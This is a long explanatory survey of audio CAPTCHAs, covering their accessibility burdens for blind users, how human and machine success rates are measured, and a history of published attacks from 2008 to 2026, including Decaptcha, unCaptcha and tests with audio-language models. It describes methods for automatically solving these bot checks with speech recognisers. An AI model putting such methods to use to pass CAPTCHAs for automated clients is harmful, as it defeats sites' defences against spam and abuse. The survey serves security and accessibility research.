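# Audio CAPTCHAs: the trade-off between adversarial noise and usability

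## What an audio CAPTCHA is and how its two failures are measured

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website sets and grades automatically to tell human visitors from programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the early ones, which asked people to read distorted letters in a picture. Sites require the test before actions that do harm when a program repeats them thousands of times, such as opening email accounts to send spam, voting in a poll or buying up concert tickets. In an audio CAPTCHA, the visitor plays a short clip, usually speech mixed with noise, and answers a question about it.

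Audio CAPTCHAs were introduced because some people cannot see the pictures in visual ones. Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a page or sends it to a braille display. A screen reader cannot read distorted letters in a picture. Web authors normally attach a written description to each image, but a description of a CAPTCHA would give the answer to any bot that read it.

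The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's technical standards, handles the conflict with an exemption in its accessibility guidelines. According to W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a site may leave the puzzle's content undescribed if a text label identifies it as a CAPTCHA and the site also offers a version for a different sense. An audio clip is the obvious way to meet the second condition, but the document argues that every interactive test shuts somebody out (a clip is useless to a person who is deaf-blind, and of little use to one who knows no English) and that the tests are becoming less secure. It recommends using such tests sparingly, letting visitors choose among several kinds, and preferring background checks that require no action from the visitor, although those may collect personal data. The document is a draft that the W3C has not formally endorsed.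 One of its editors, Sajka (2025), wrote in December 2025 that the group still considered it under revision but had made no recent edits.

### From playback to verdict

*When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's reCAPTCHA and AWS WAF, a traffic filter from Amazon's cloud business, still offer audio CAPTCHAs. According to Google's *Accessibility* help page, a visitor who meets a picture puzzle in reCAPTCHA presses a button marked "Get an audio challenge", presses Play, types the numbers in the clip and submits them. The R key replays the clip, and a link downloads it as an MP3 file. A correct answer ticks the reCAPTCHA checkbox, and a wrong one brings up a new clip. A pass expires after a while, so someone who fills in forms slowly may have to start again. Amazon's version, shown in AWS's *CAPTCHA puzzle examples*, plays spoken instructions over background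 noise, and the visitor types the text the instructions call for.

Neither procedure requires visitors to prove that they need audio. Sites could reserve the clip for registered disabled users, but the W3C editors report that disabled people and their organisations usually oppose such registers strongly because of privacy and stigma. A bot can therefore request audio too, and take whichever test is easier for it. If a program passes 1% of a site's picture puzzles and 40% of its audio clips, it can choose audio every time and pass 40% of the time, however hard the pictures are. *unCaptcha*, an automated attack on reCAPTCHA as it stood in 2017, attacked the audio challenge using free public speech-recognition services.

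One defence is to withhold the audio clip from suspicious visitors. According to the W3C editors, reCAPTCHA sometimes did this, showing a message that the visitor's computer or network "may be sending automated queries". This is an annoyance for sighted visitors, but it leaves blind visitors with no other way in.

### Listening through a screen reader

Audio CAPTCHAs are harder than visual ones, even for people who hear well. In *Blind and Human*, Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues (2020) compiled earlier measurements in which visual CAPTCHAs took 9.8 seconds on average, with a 93% success rate, while audio CAPTCHAs took 51 seconds, with a 50% success rate. They also cite a 2017 survey by the accessibility organisation WebAIM, in which 90% of 1,792 respondents with visual impairments called audio CAPTCHAs somewhat or very difficult.

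Audio CAPTCHAs are hard to use partly because the clip and the screen reader play through the same speakers. The playback button and the answer box are usually separate. *jCAPTCHA* (Davidson, Renaud and Li, 2014) describes how the screen reader narrates the page as a user moves between them and may talk over the recording. Typing makes this worse because the screen reader speaks each letter as the user enters it, while the clip has already moved on to the next one.

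The alternative is to listen first and type afterwards, but the user must then remember the whole string while finding the text box again. Users told researchers that this was like having the picture and the answer box of a visual CAPTCHA on different web pages. A sighted user can also look at a picture for as long as necessary, while a listener has to replay the clip. Where a site reads out the same characters it shows, a sighted listener can check the sound against the image. *Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) lists the lack of that check among the burdens on blind users.

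Some of these difficulties come from the interface rather than the sound, and a better design can fix them. Davidson and colleagues let people start the clip with the full-stop key while the cursor stayed in the answer box, and Google's R key does something similar for replays. But a web developer posting on a Google Cloud forum as WebdevUTRGV (April 2026) reported that keyboard focus still behaves inconsistently when a reCAPTCHA v2 challenge opens and closes, and that website owners cannot fix this because they don't control the frame the widget runs in. A success rate measured on sighted volunteers using a mouse does not capture these difficulties.

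### Software that answers

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into text. Abdullah and colleagues divide this process into three stages. Preprocessing filters out noise and frequencies that carry little speech. Feature extraction cuts the signal into short overlapping frames and keeps a compact description of each. Decoding, usually done by a trained model, turns those descriptions into words. An attacker doesn't need a perfect transcript, because a lookup table can correct some errors, such as by changing "too" to 2. Designers of audio CAPTCHAs first tried to defeat ASR with random noise, which is background sound or distortion not tailored to any particular speech model. Later they used adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a sound computed to make a speech model transcribe it wrongly while people still understand it.

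A large audio-language model (LALM) takes sound and written instructions together and can answer questions about the recording. Bao and colleagues name GPT-Realtime-2, Qwen3.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio as current examples. These models process birdsong and engine noise as well as speech. Asked to count the birds in a clip of mixed sounds, an LALM can return a number, whereas a speech recogniser alone would have nothing useful to transcribe. An attacker can get some of the same flexibility by passing a speech recogniser's transcripts to a text model, which works out the answer from the words. Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*.

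Audio CAPTCHAs set two kinds of task. In a transcription task, the listener writes down what the voice says. In a rule task, the listener counts, calculates or classifies. (Fanelle and colleagues and Ding and colleagues call these "content-based" and "rule-based", while Bao and colleagues call them "transcription-based" and "reasoning-based".) Fanelle and colleagues used both kinds. One of their clips contains the characters 8G6JVF, which the listener types. Another contains 6R169Y6 and asks how many times 6 occurs, which is 3. Rule tasks like this one demand less memory, since the listener keeps only a running count. They also used to require a step beyond speech recognition. That step never gave much protection when the sounds were spoken letters and digits, because a program can easily count them once it has the transcript, and large audio language models (LALMs) have weakened the protection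 for other sounds too.

Test results also depend on what the researchers let the attacker know. A black-box attacker can only collect challenges and query models. A white-box attacker knows how the scheme makes its clips, or trains a model on samples of them. Ding and colleagues tested black-box attackers and excluded models fine-tuned on the special type of speech their design uses. Abdullah and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the generating algorithm perfectly and might also train a recogniser on its output. Bao and colleagues assumed an attacker between these two, who may put design details and labelled examples into a prompt but may not retrain the model.

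An attacker can mount a white-box attack without a leak from inside the company. *Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs* (Tam, Hyde and colleagues, 2008) collected 1,000 clips from each of three websites, used manual transcriptions, and trained classifiers on 900 clips from each set. Anyone with enough patience could have done this, so a machine score of zero against a black-box attacker is weak evidence that a CAPTCHA would stop a determined one.

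### Two rates and the gap between them

An audio CAPTCHA can fail by turning people away or by letting programs through. The human success rate is the share of challenges that people pass, and the machine success rate is the share that an automated solver passes. Bao and colleagues call these the human and machine acceptance rates. The human-machine gap is the human rate minus the machine rate. It is meaningful only if both rates come from the same scheme under the same passing rule, since allowing one wrong character makes challenges easier for both people and programs.

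Neither rate means much alone. Suppose a designer records six spoken digits and can turn the background noise up or down.

| Background noise | Human success rate | Machine success rate | Human-machine gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 0 points |
| Moderate | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Heavy | 12% | 1% | 11 points |

The clean recording has the highest human pass rate but stops nobody, while heavy noise has the lowest machine pass rate but turns away 88 of every 100 people. Moderate noise has the widest gap between the two rates, but it also protects the site poorly, because a bot that passes 30% of the time needs only three or four tries on average. The same 50-point gap could come from a human rate of 51% and a machine rate of 1%, a test that would block almost every bot attempt but fail nearly half of people. The gap is useful for comparing schemes, but it cannot replace the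 two rates.

The gap between human and solver success rates can be narrow on real schemes. Ding and colleagues tested seven existing audio CAPTCHAs and found an average human success rate of 61.90% on the first attempt. Their ASR-based solvers reached 49.99%, about 12 points lower.

A machine success rate should also be compared with the chance level, which is the success rate of a guesser who ignores the sound. A string of six characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits has 36⁶ possible answers, about 2.2 billion, so a random guess almost never succeeds. If the listener has to count how many of ten sounds are birds, there are only eleven possible answers, from 0 to 10, and a random guess is right about 9% of the time. A 9% machine success rate would therefore prove real recognition on the first task, but on the second it could come from guessing alone.

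Guessers can also do better than picking at random. Fanelle and colleagues considered sums of five single-digit numbers, each added or subtracted, with totals from −36 to 45. That makes 82 possible answers, so a random guess succeeds slightly more than 1% of the time. But the totals cluster around 5, and they estimated that a program answering "5" every time would pass about 3% of the challenges. The fair chance level is therefore the success rate of the best fixed guess. To keep it low, a designer needs many possible answers and has to spread them out.

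Even a low machine success rate matters because a bot can keep trying. At a success rate of *p*, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each pass. In the heavy-noise example above, that is 100 attempts, so 100,000 attempts would open about 1,000 accounts. If each attempt costs a hundredth of a cent, an account costs one cent. People cannot retry that many times. A person with a 12% chance of passing each clip has a 68% chance of failing three in a row, if each clip is an independent trial. That assumption understates the risk for someone whose hearing makes it hard to separate the voice from the noise, because they will tend to fail every time.

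Researchers have not agreed on how often a program must pass a CAPTCHA before it counts as broken. Davidson and colleagues repeat a 2005 design target in which people pass about 90% of the time and programs 0.01%. Tam and colleagues considered a CAPTCHA broken once a program passed 5% of the time, and Abdullah and colleagues set the threshold at 1%. The strictest figure is 500 times smaller than the loosest, so the same data can make a scheme secure by one study's standard and broken by another's.

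Much of the disagreement is about how easily an attacker can keep trying. Abdullah and colleagues gave their attacker unlimited tries, which no careful service would allow. A site that cuts off repeated failures can tolerate a higher machine success rate than one that does not. Amazon Web Services concedes that machine learning has solved many of its puzzles, and now defends them mainly as a way to increase the resources that large-scale abuse requires. It says they also remain useful against less sophisticated bots.

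## Spoken digits in background noise, 2008 to 2014

Audio CAPTCHAs began from the belief that people recognise noisy or distorted speech far more reliably than software does. Kochanski, Lopresti and Shih (2002) analysed 18 sets of distortions and proposed a test on this basis in *A reverse turing test using speech*. Websites adopted a simple version in which users transcribed a few random digits or letters read out over hiss, music or other people talking.

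In general, people did understand speech in noise better than machines. Meyer (2013) played spoken digits in noise to ten people with normal hearing and ran the same recordings through a reference speech recogniser. The signal-to-noise ratio measures the strength of the speech relative to the noise, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and every extra 10 dB multiplies the relative power of the speech by ten. To match the listeners, the recogniser needed a ratio 10 or 21 dB higher than theirs, depending on its training.

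On CAPTCHAs, though, machines often did better than people because the conditions were different. An attacker can train a solver on the voices and background sounds that one site uses, and a solver that fails half the time is still useful. A human visitor has to get a whole string of digits right, usually without practice.

### Find the digits, then name them

Tam and colleagues attacked audio CAPTCHAs from Google, Digg (a site where people voted on links), and an early version of reCAPTCHA, using 900 training clips per site. Their attack first found the stretches of each clip that held a spoken character (segmentation), then decided which character each one was (classification).

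Tam and colleagues segmented clips by loudness. Their solver found the loudest peak in the clip, cut out a fixed-length window around it, and passed the window to a classifier, which labelled it as a digit, a letter or noise. The solver then moved on to the next loudest peak. The classifier took as input a short list of numbers summarising how the energy in the window was distributed across frequencies. Of the three learning algorithms they tried, the best was the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that most cleanly separates examples of different classes.

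With that algorithm, the solver got 71% of Digg's clips exactly right, 67% of Google's and 45% of reCAPTCHA's. reCAPTCHA accepted answers with one mistake, which raises the solver's success rate there to 58%. The same allowance would give 96% on Digg and 92% on Google, but the researchers did not know whether those sites allowed it. Each rate comes from only 100 test clips and could be off by nine or ten points, but all of them are far above the 5% at which a CAPTCHA was considered broken.

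The differences between the sites are consistent with the background noise each one used. Digg used static, or something like trickling water, which produces no peaks that resemble a voice. Google played human speech backwards, which made the digits harder to find, but it reused the same background. reCAPTCHA also used backward speech, with a larger stock of it, and had several speakers read the digits. Tam and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA with a small vocabulary should have many speakers and background noise that sounds like their voices.

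They also report that people passed reCAPTCHA's audio test only 70% of the time, 12 percentage points above the solver's 58%. The two rates may not be comparable, because the site had by then switched to heavier distortion and a larger vocabulary (the numbers 0 to 99), and the 70% may be for the newer version.

### Decaptcha against six services

Bursztein, Beauxis and colleagues built a more general solver called Decaptcha and trained it separately for each of six services (*The Failure of Noise-Based Non-Continuous Audio Captchas*, 2011). The attack depends on the gaps between spoken characters that make a captcha "non-continuous".

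Decaptcha divides a clip into windows of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds and measures the average energy in each. It treats a stretch of audio as a character if the stretch lasts at least 0.4 seconds and its energy rises above a chosen level, then dips below it at the end. The program tries many combinations of window length and level, and keeps the largest values that yield the right number of characters. That number was known in advance because each of the six services used a fixed number of characters.

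Decaptcha usually identifies each character from the cepstrum, a frequency analysis of the sound's frequency spectrum. The cepstrum separates the pitch of the voice from the effect of the throat and mouth, which distinguishes one word from another. The program then runs one classifier for each possible character and picks the character with the highest score.

Even for the hardest schemes, training took only 300 labelled clips and about 20 minutes, after which an ordinary desktop computer could solve tens of clips a minute. On the payment service Authorize.net, performance levelled off after about 200 labelled characters, the equivalent of 40 clips.

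The table compares Decaptcha's results with estimates of how often people solved clips from the same services. The estimates come from *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs* (Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

| Service | What the listener hears | People (estimate) | Decaptcha, clips attempted | Decaptcha, all clips | Human-machine gap |
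|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize.net | 5 letters or digits, one woman, almost no noise | 59% | 89% | 89% | −30 points |
| eBay | 6 digits, various speakers, background noise | 63% | 83% | 71% | −8 points |
| Microsoft | 10 digits, various speakers, several conversations | 38% | 49% | 39% | −1 point |
| Digg | 5 letters, one woman, steady hiss | 38% | 41% | 41% | −3 points |
| Yahoo | 7 digits, one child, other children's voices | 68% | 45% | 45% | 23 points |
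| reCAPTCHA | 8 digits, various speakers, conversations and decoy sounds | 47% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 45.5 points |

The two Decaptcha columns differ because the program skipped clips where it could not find the right number of characters. Its headline rates cover only the clips it attempted. Multiplying them by the share attempted gives the rate over all clips, which is lower for eBay and Microsoft. A bot can often skip a clip by asking for another, so the headline rate is the relevant one on a site that penalises only wrong answers.

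On four of the six services, the program did at least as well as people. The human figures are rough because the researchers had collected the clips from live websites and did not know the right answers. They gave each clip to three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and scored the answers by agreement. They counted all three answers as correct if they matched, and two as correct if only two matched. If all three differed, the researchers assumed that one was right.

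Under that rule, no service can score below 33%, even if the workers understand none of its clips. Digg and Microsoft scored 38%, just above that minimum, and all three workers agreed on only 1% to 2% of their clips. The true human rates for these two services could be much lower. Other features of the study lower the estimates. The workers were not told whether to expect letters or digits, earned at most 50 cents for a set of 24 clips, and mostly spoke a first language other than English. About half gave up on the audio tasks. The background survey did not ask about sight, so the figures cannot be used to assess how blind people in particular performed.

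Decaptcha's rates may also be too high if it was tested on unusually clear clips. Bursztein and colleagues counted a clip as labelled only when three workers agreed on its contents. Only about 10% of the new clips from Microsoft, reCAPTCHA and Yahoo met that standard, and sometimes all three workers gave the same wrong answer, so the researchers transcribed 200 test clips from each of these services themselves. Any test clips that came from the pool of agreed answers would have been the ones people found clearest. The small negative gaps for Digg and Microsoft are therefore weak evidence of whether people or programs are better at the task, and they don't make a scheme secure when a program passed it about 40% of the time.

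### How training cancels the noise

A recogniser trained only on clean speech cannot separate a word from the noise around it. If it is trained on digits in the same noise, the noise is common to every example and does not help identify the digit, so the recogniser learns to discount it and rely on the differences between digits.

Bohr, Shome and Simon (2008), in *Improving Auditory CAPTCHA Security*, measured how training on distorted audio affects a digit recogniser. They first trained it on about 2,000 clean recordings of single digits and tested it on distorted ones. Then they retrained it on digits with the same distortion as the test. They ran both tests on digits cut from Google's and Facebook's CAPTCHAs, and on digits with several backgrounds of their own.

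| Background | Digits recognised after training on clean speech | Digits recognised after training on the same distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Babble (ten random digits mixed together) | 55% | 90% |
| Google's CAPTCHA | 42% | 98% |
| Chatter from a crowded room | 28.5% | 80% |
| Facebook's CAPTCHA | 27% | 62.5% |
| Cheering and chatter, with babble over the end of each digit | 23% | 80% |

These rates are for single digits, where a guess is right 10% of the time, and the effect on a whole string is much larger. If errors on different digits were independent, the recogniser would solve a five-digit Google clip 1.3% of the time after clean training and 90% of the time after training on Google's noise. For the mixture in the last row, which the researchers considered their best design, the rate would rise from 0.06% to 33%. Real errors cluster in the worst clips, so multiplying single-digit rates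 tends to underestimate how often the recogniser solves a whole clip.

Retraining the recogniser on the noise also changes how the backgrounds rank. Google's noise protects better than babble against a recogniser trained on clean speech, but worse against one trained on the noise, so a designer who tested only with an off-the-shelf recogniser would have picked the wrong one. Facebook's CAPTCHA held up best after retraining, although a recogniser that gets 62.5% of digits right would still solve a five-digit string nearly one time in ten.

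The variety of the noise matters more here than its loudness. Hendrik Meutzner, a speech researcher at Ruhr-Universität Bochum, explained that the sounds and speech patterns in common audio CAPTCHAs were "often very similar and repeating", which made it especially easy to train a recogniser on them. People who use the same site often may get used to its voices, but they don't get 300 labelled clips to learn from, as a recogniser does.

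Abdullah and colleagues argue that noise reduces comprehension for both people and machines, and that simply adding more of it fails to exploit the differences between the two. Random noise usually has to be loud to cause an error because it is not aimed at the points where a recogniser confuses one word with another, whereas a computed perturbation can be much quieter.

### Hiss, music and other voices

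One problem that loud noise causes for listeners is masking. The inner ear sorts sound by frequency, and if the noise is much stronger than the speech in some band, the speech in that band is lost. Steady hiss covers the whole frequency range, and as it gets louder, weak high-pitched consonants such as the "s" in "six" become inaudible early. In the tests by Bohr and colleagues, short digits such as "six" were among those that listeners most often got wrong.

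The other problem arises when the noise is itself speech. The digit may be audible, but so is another voice, and the listener has to decide which one to write down. People can follow one speaker in a crowded room partly because voices differ in pitch and come from different directions. A CAPTCHA gives them fewer of these cues, particularly if it mixes all the audio into a single channel and changes the speaker with every digit.

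To compare types of noise, Bursztein and colleagues generated artificial clips of six digits and ran Decaptcha on 2,000 of them for each type, at signal-to-noise ratios from 30 dB down to −5 dB. (Their printed formula gives half as many decibels as the usual one, so −5 dB may correspond to −10 dB in other studies.)

Steady noise, such as white noise or a constant buzz, caused the sharpest drop in Decaptcha's accuracy, but only below about 5 dB. It adds roughly the same energy to every window, so the peaks where somebody is speaking remain visible until the noise nearly hides them. By then people cannot make out the digits either. The researchers recommended using steady noise only as quiet background noise.

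Short, repetitive distortions, such as echoes, the crackle of old audio equipment, and bursts of noise every tenth of a second, were even less useful. Decaptcha's accuracy stayed above 80% at every ratio tested, except with the bursts, which cut it to 64% at worst. Averaging over a long enough window smooths such sounds away. A designer could make each one last as long as a digit, but then listeners would have trouble too. Bohr and colleagues' recogniser had similarly identified around 90% of digits with an echo.

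Music and singing gave the best protection. The researchers used a Chopin polonaise, Gregorian chant and a Nina Simone song. They classed these, along with competing speech, as "semantic noise", which resembles a spoken digit in everything except meaning. A sung note can produce a peak of the same height and length as a digit, so the program cannot discard it by loudness alone. They argued that people can tolerate this noise even when it is loud because they can choose which voice to follow.

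They did not test that argument on people. They ran the artificial clips only through the program and based their claims about people on what is known about hearing and on their own trouble getting transcripts of real clips. Bohr and colleagues used only two listeners, both of them authors who knew the recordings. They counted a distortion as intelligible if the listeners got no more than 3% of single digits wrong. That standard is looser than it appears, because someone who hears each digit correctly 97% of the time will get all ten digits of a string right only about 74% of the time.

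### The price of competing voices

reCAPTCHA, which Decaptcha solved only 1.5% of the time, was the commercial service that used this kind of noise. Besides conversation in the background, each clip had about two vocal sounds that looked just like digits in the waveform. Decaptcha attempted nearly every clip, so it usually found eight segments, but some of them held decoys. It got only 40% of the individual digits right. Its success rate was still above the 1% that the researchers regarded as a break, and a bot would have needed about 67 attempts per pass.

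This is the widest gap in the table, and people still failed more than half the time. Each clip took them about 30 seconds, and the 2010 study estimated an expected time of 64 seconds to pass, including retries, compared with 20 seconds on Authorize.net. The expected time was about 100 seconds for Google's audio CAPTCHA, which also inserted decoy words such as "now" and "it". The Decaptcha team dropped Google from its attack and called the clips ineffective as CAPTCHAs because it could not get reliable answers from people.

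Decoys only partly explain these times, because the services also differed in speed, length and number of speakers. *Usability Study of Auditory CAPTCHA* isolated the effect of similarity more directly. Listeners heard a target voice against either ordinary conversation or material that sounded like the target, and they made significantly more errors with the similar material. They made the fewest errors, and were happiest, when the two voices differed most in pitch.

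That conflicts with the advice from Tam and colleagues to make the noise sound like the speakers. A very different voice is easier for people to ignore, but a program can learn to ignore it too, while a very similar voice confuses both. In 2011, competing speech could hinder Decaptcha more than people because Decaptcha located the digits before trying to recognise them. The researchers expected this advantage to be temporary and described a solver that would do both together. Ding and colleagues now rate modern speech recognisers as close to humans on noisy and distorted speech.

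In 2012 the hacker group DC949 failed to break a new version of reCAPTCHA's audio challenge. The group had written a solver, *Stiltwalker*, for the earlier version, but the service then changed the clips. On the *Stiltwalker* page, the group reported that it had no new attack because its members could not solve the new clips themselves. They got 0 of 30 right by hand and went after other sites instead.

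Thirty clips is a small sample. A person with a 10% chance of solving each one would fail all of them about 4% of the time. But the result shows that this defence worked by depriving attackers of training data, since a solver has to be trained on correctly labelled clips. If no listener can make out the digits, no one can label the clips, and blind visitors can't pass the test either.

### Digits without pauses

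The other apparent exception was continuous speech. If the digits run together, no dips in loudness mark where one ends and the next begins, so a solver that starts by cutting the clip into pieces cannot locate the cuts. By March 2014 reCAPTCHA was using clips of 6 to 12 digits, with some digits in blocks that a synthetic voice read unnaturally fast.

Darnstädt, Meutzner and Kolossa, in *Reducing the Cost of Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs by Active and Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked these clips with a full speech recogniser. It represents each digit as a chain of 18 short states that the sound passes through in order, and has a separate chain for silence and noise. It then searches for the sequence of chains that best fits the whole recording. This search identifies the digits and the boundaries between them together, so the solver doesn't have to find the boundaries in advance. The Decaptcha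 team had anticipated essentially this combined design.

The recogniser transcribed 61% of clips exactly. An earlier attack of the same type, by Sano, Otsuka and Okuno in 2013, used a similar amount of training data and transcribed 17% exactly, or 52% with at most one mistake. reCAPTCHA still accepted answers with one mistake, so the newer recogniser would probably have passed more than 61% of the time. All the clips had the same steady background noise, so the recogniser had little to adapt to.

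The training answers came from 12 people in a controlled listening test. Four of them heard each clip, and the researchers kept only the 336 clips on which at least three agreed. They do not report how often an individual listener was right, so the 61% cannot be compared with a human rate. They also told the listeners beforehand how the clips were built, which helped them in a way that website visitors are not helped. As with Decaptcha, discarding the disputed clips probably left an easier set for the solver.

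Ruhr-Universität Bochum describes a design by Meutzner and Kolossa in which the digits partly overlap and have an added echo. Overlapping digits are harder for this kind of recogniser than missing pauses, because it treats each moment of sound as part of a single digit, even when two are being spoken at once.

For most sites, the attacker's main expense was paying people to label the clips. At the highest rate in the 2010 study, three answers for each of 300 clips would have cost under $20. If only one clip in ten produced three matching answers, as with the harder services, getting 300 such clips would still have cost under $200.

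Darnstädt and colleagues cut the number of labels further in two ways. In active learning, people label only the clips that the solver classifies with the least confidence. In semi-supervised learning, the solver labels the remaining clips and retrains on those labels. They compared the methods on Aurora-5, a public collection of real digit recordings with noise added, at 10 dB. Ordinary training gave an average error rate of 20% with 500 to 600 labelled words, while using both methods in succession gave 17% with fewer than 200. By 2017 attackers could skip the labelling by using ready-made speech recognisers, as *unCaptcha* did.

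## Google's audio reCAPTCHA and other deployed challenges

Google has repeatedly changed reCAPTCHA's audio clips after somebody broke them. According to *unCaptcha*, the clips moved from digits to sentences and groups of words after Tam and colleagues recommended a larger vocabulary in 2008. In 2012 DC949 passed more than 99% of the clips then in use. Google went back to digits, added background noise and varied the number of digits per clip, but DC949's rewritten solver still passed 61%. It passed 60% of the next version, which resembled the first.

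The exceptions in this history are the clips with decoy voices, which defeated Decaptcha, and the clips that DC949's members could not transcribe by ear. Both kinds were also very hard for people.

### Ten digits and six free recognisers

By 2016 reCAPTCHA's audio clips contained only four or five digits, and a proof of concept showed that Google's own speech recogniser could transcribe a whole clip at once. Soon after, Google lengthened its hardest clips to ten digits and added background noise to each one. Kevin Bock and colleagues at the University of Maryland built *unCaptcha* to attack this version.

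reCAPTCHA first rated how suspicious a visitor looked, based partly on their history with Google's services. Visitors rated low only had to tick a box, those in the middle might get a short string of numbers, and those rated suspicious got the ten-digit clip. Visitors with no Google history got this hardest test by default, and they would include blind people who block tracking cookies as well as bots.

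The noise stopped between digits, so the solver could split a clip at the silences and send each digit to six free online speech recognisers. These services were built for ordinary speech and often returned a word that sounded like the digit, such as "free" for 3, so the researchers compiled a table of 129 such corrections. The solver then chose each digit by a weighted vote, which gave more weight to the more accurate services and the closer-sounding words.

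The best single service identified 67% of digits after the corrections and passed only about 10% of clips. Combining services helped because they made different mistakes. The best pair passed 47% of clips, the best four 78%, and all six 80%. The services most often missed "6", which listeners in earlier studies also found hard to hear in noise. When the solver answered "6" for every sound that none of the services could identify, it passed 85.15% of the 459 test clips.

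The solver reached that rate partly because reCAPTCHA accepted nine correct digits out of ten. It got 93.4% of individual digits right. If its errors were independent, it would get all ten digits right about 51% of the time (0.934¹⁰) and exactly nine right about 36% of the time (10 × 0.934⁹ × 0.066). The total of 86% is close to the measured rate, so allowing one mistake raised the solver's success rate by roughly 35 percentage points. Without that allowance, the pass rate of a person who heard each digit as accurately as the solver would fall by the same amount. The researchers did not measure how often people passed these clips.

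The attack cost almost nothing at small scale. It ran on a free Amazon cloud machine with one virtual processor and 1 GB of memory. The strictest speech service allowed 60 minutes of free audio a month, enough for about 190 clips of average length. Beyond that, an attacker would have to pay or open new accounts, and many of the services used only reCAPTCHA to block automated sign-ups.

The solver could also request unlimited new clips, so it could have skipped any clip for which its confidence was low. Although a clip took 19 seconds to play on average, reCAPTCHA accepted answers from the solver, which needed only 5.4 seconds. The researchers suggested rejecting answers that arrive before the clip could have finished, but a bot can easily be programmed to wait.

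Speech services could recognise CAPTCHA clips and refuse to transcribe them, so the researchers also built a solver that worked offline. It compared each digit with recordings they had already labelled and chose the closest match. With 250 labelled clips, which one person could prepare in under an hour and a half, it passed 51% of the time. Google also reused recordings. About 13% of the 4,590 digits in the test clips were repeats, and from this the researchers estimated that Google had about 36,500 recordings, few enough for an attacker to collect and label.

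Other services were also weak. In the same year, Solanki and colleagues found that off-the-shelf speech recognition could break multiple deployed audio schemes, according to *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025).

### From digits to phrases

The Maryland researchers reported the attack to Google in March 2017, the day after their prototype first worked. By July Google had improved the audio challenge's detection of automated browsers, but the speech-recognition part of the attack still worked. In October The Next Web (2017) quoted the researchers as saying that some clips now contained "small snippets of spoken text" as well as digits. Google then switched from digits to spoken phrases.

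The researchers had themselves recommended a larger vocabulary as an immediate fix. Their correction table worked because every answer was one of ten digits, so if a recogniser transcribed a digit as "free", it was almost certainly a 3. If any English word is possible, "free" may be correct, so the table no longer helps.

The new clips stopped the original program but were easier for speech recognisers. In June 2018 the same project's *unCaptcha2* passed about 90% of challenges with a single request to one free speech service, and no longer needed the splitting, voting or correction table. Commercial recognisers are designed for ordinary phrases and can use the surrounding words to work out an unclear one, whereas an isolated digit in noise gives them no context. The 2017 paper had warned that familiar phrases were unlikely to protect a CAPTCHA for long, because speech recognisers were learning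 to use context as people do.

The researchers told Google in June 2018 that its changes had made the system less secure. They waited six months before publishing their code with Google's agreement, as The Register's *Google-whisperers beat reCaptcha voice challenge with 90% success rate* (2019) reported. Google ruled that the attack was outside the scope of its bug bounty programme.

In January 2021, two and a half years after the warning, the researcher Nikolai Tschacher showed that the method still worked. The Hacker News (2021) quotes him as saying that Google's commercial speech-to-text service returned the right answer to Google's audio challenges "in over 97% of all cases".

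These rates do not form a trend, because each comes from different clips and a different solver. Oberthür, Steinebach and Battis (2023), in *Audio captcha breaking and consequences for human users*, reached a lower rate, about 81%, with a program that combined two common speech-to-text methods. They wanted to get past CAPTCHAs so they could automatically collect public information from websites.

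By 2025 an attacker no longer needed an online service to solve these challenges, because OpenAI had released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio, for anyone to run. *Aura-CAPTCHA* cites evaluations in which the "tiny" version of Whisper was 97% accurate on digit-based audio CAPTCHAs, while cloud services from Google, Microsoft and Deepgram reached 99% for less than one cent per challenge. If those accuracies refer to whole clips, solving a thousand challenges with a cloud service would cost about $10 at most. If they refer to single digits, the tiny version of Whisper would get every digit of a ten-digit clip right about 74% of the time.

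In the same year, Aubry and colleagues published a workshop paper, *Bypassing Audio reCAPTCHA with Automatic Speech Recognition Models*. Ding and colleagues cite it as evidence that modern recognisers can get past many deployed audio CAPTCHAs despite the added noise.

### Seven schemes in January 2026

Ding and colleagues gave the same clips to people and to current kinds of software. They collected 30 clips from each of seven schemes to compare with their own design, which uses speech that only people are meant to decode. They overstate when they describe all seven schemes as widely deployed. Google, Geetest, MTCaptcha and Arkose Labs run commercial services, but Telephone is an open-source library for generating CAPTCHAs, and Math and Character come from research by Fanelle and colleagues.

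Three of the solvers were large audio-language models: Qwen-Audio-Chat, its successor Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, and SeaLLMs-Audio-7B. The researchers ran each one with a plain request and again with a request to reason step by step. The other two solvers transcribed the speech with OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcript or its smaller "mini" version, then passed the transcript to GPT-4o to work out the answer. The researchers ran the transcription step both with and without hints about the task, so the five solvers produced ten results for each scheme.

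The table gives the lowest and highest of the ten. The last column is an estimate calculated from the published human results.

| Scheme | What the listener does | Machine success rate, lowest to highest | Clips that all three listeners passed first time | Estimated first-attempt rate per listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geetest | Types numbers spoken without noise | 93–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | Types distorted speech heard in noise | 70–97% | 23% | 62% |
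| Character | Counts how often one digit occurs | 17–97% | 50% | 79% |
| Math | Solves a spoken sum | 0–63% | 80% | 93% |
| MTCaptcha | Types numbers spoken over music | 10–47% | 80% | 93% |
| Arkose Labs | Identifies and classifies sounds | 3–47% | 77% | 92% |
| Telephone | Types speech of telephone quality, in noise | 3–30% | 23% | 62% |

An attacker can try several solvers and keep the best, so the upper end of each range matters most. Ding and colleagues report averages of 41.67% for the audio-language models and 49.99% for the solvers that transcribe first, but the best result on each scheme averages 69%. That figure slightly overstates an attacker's success, because the best of ten results on only 30 clips will be partly due to luck.

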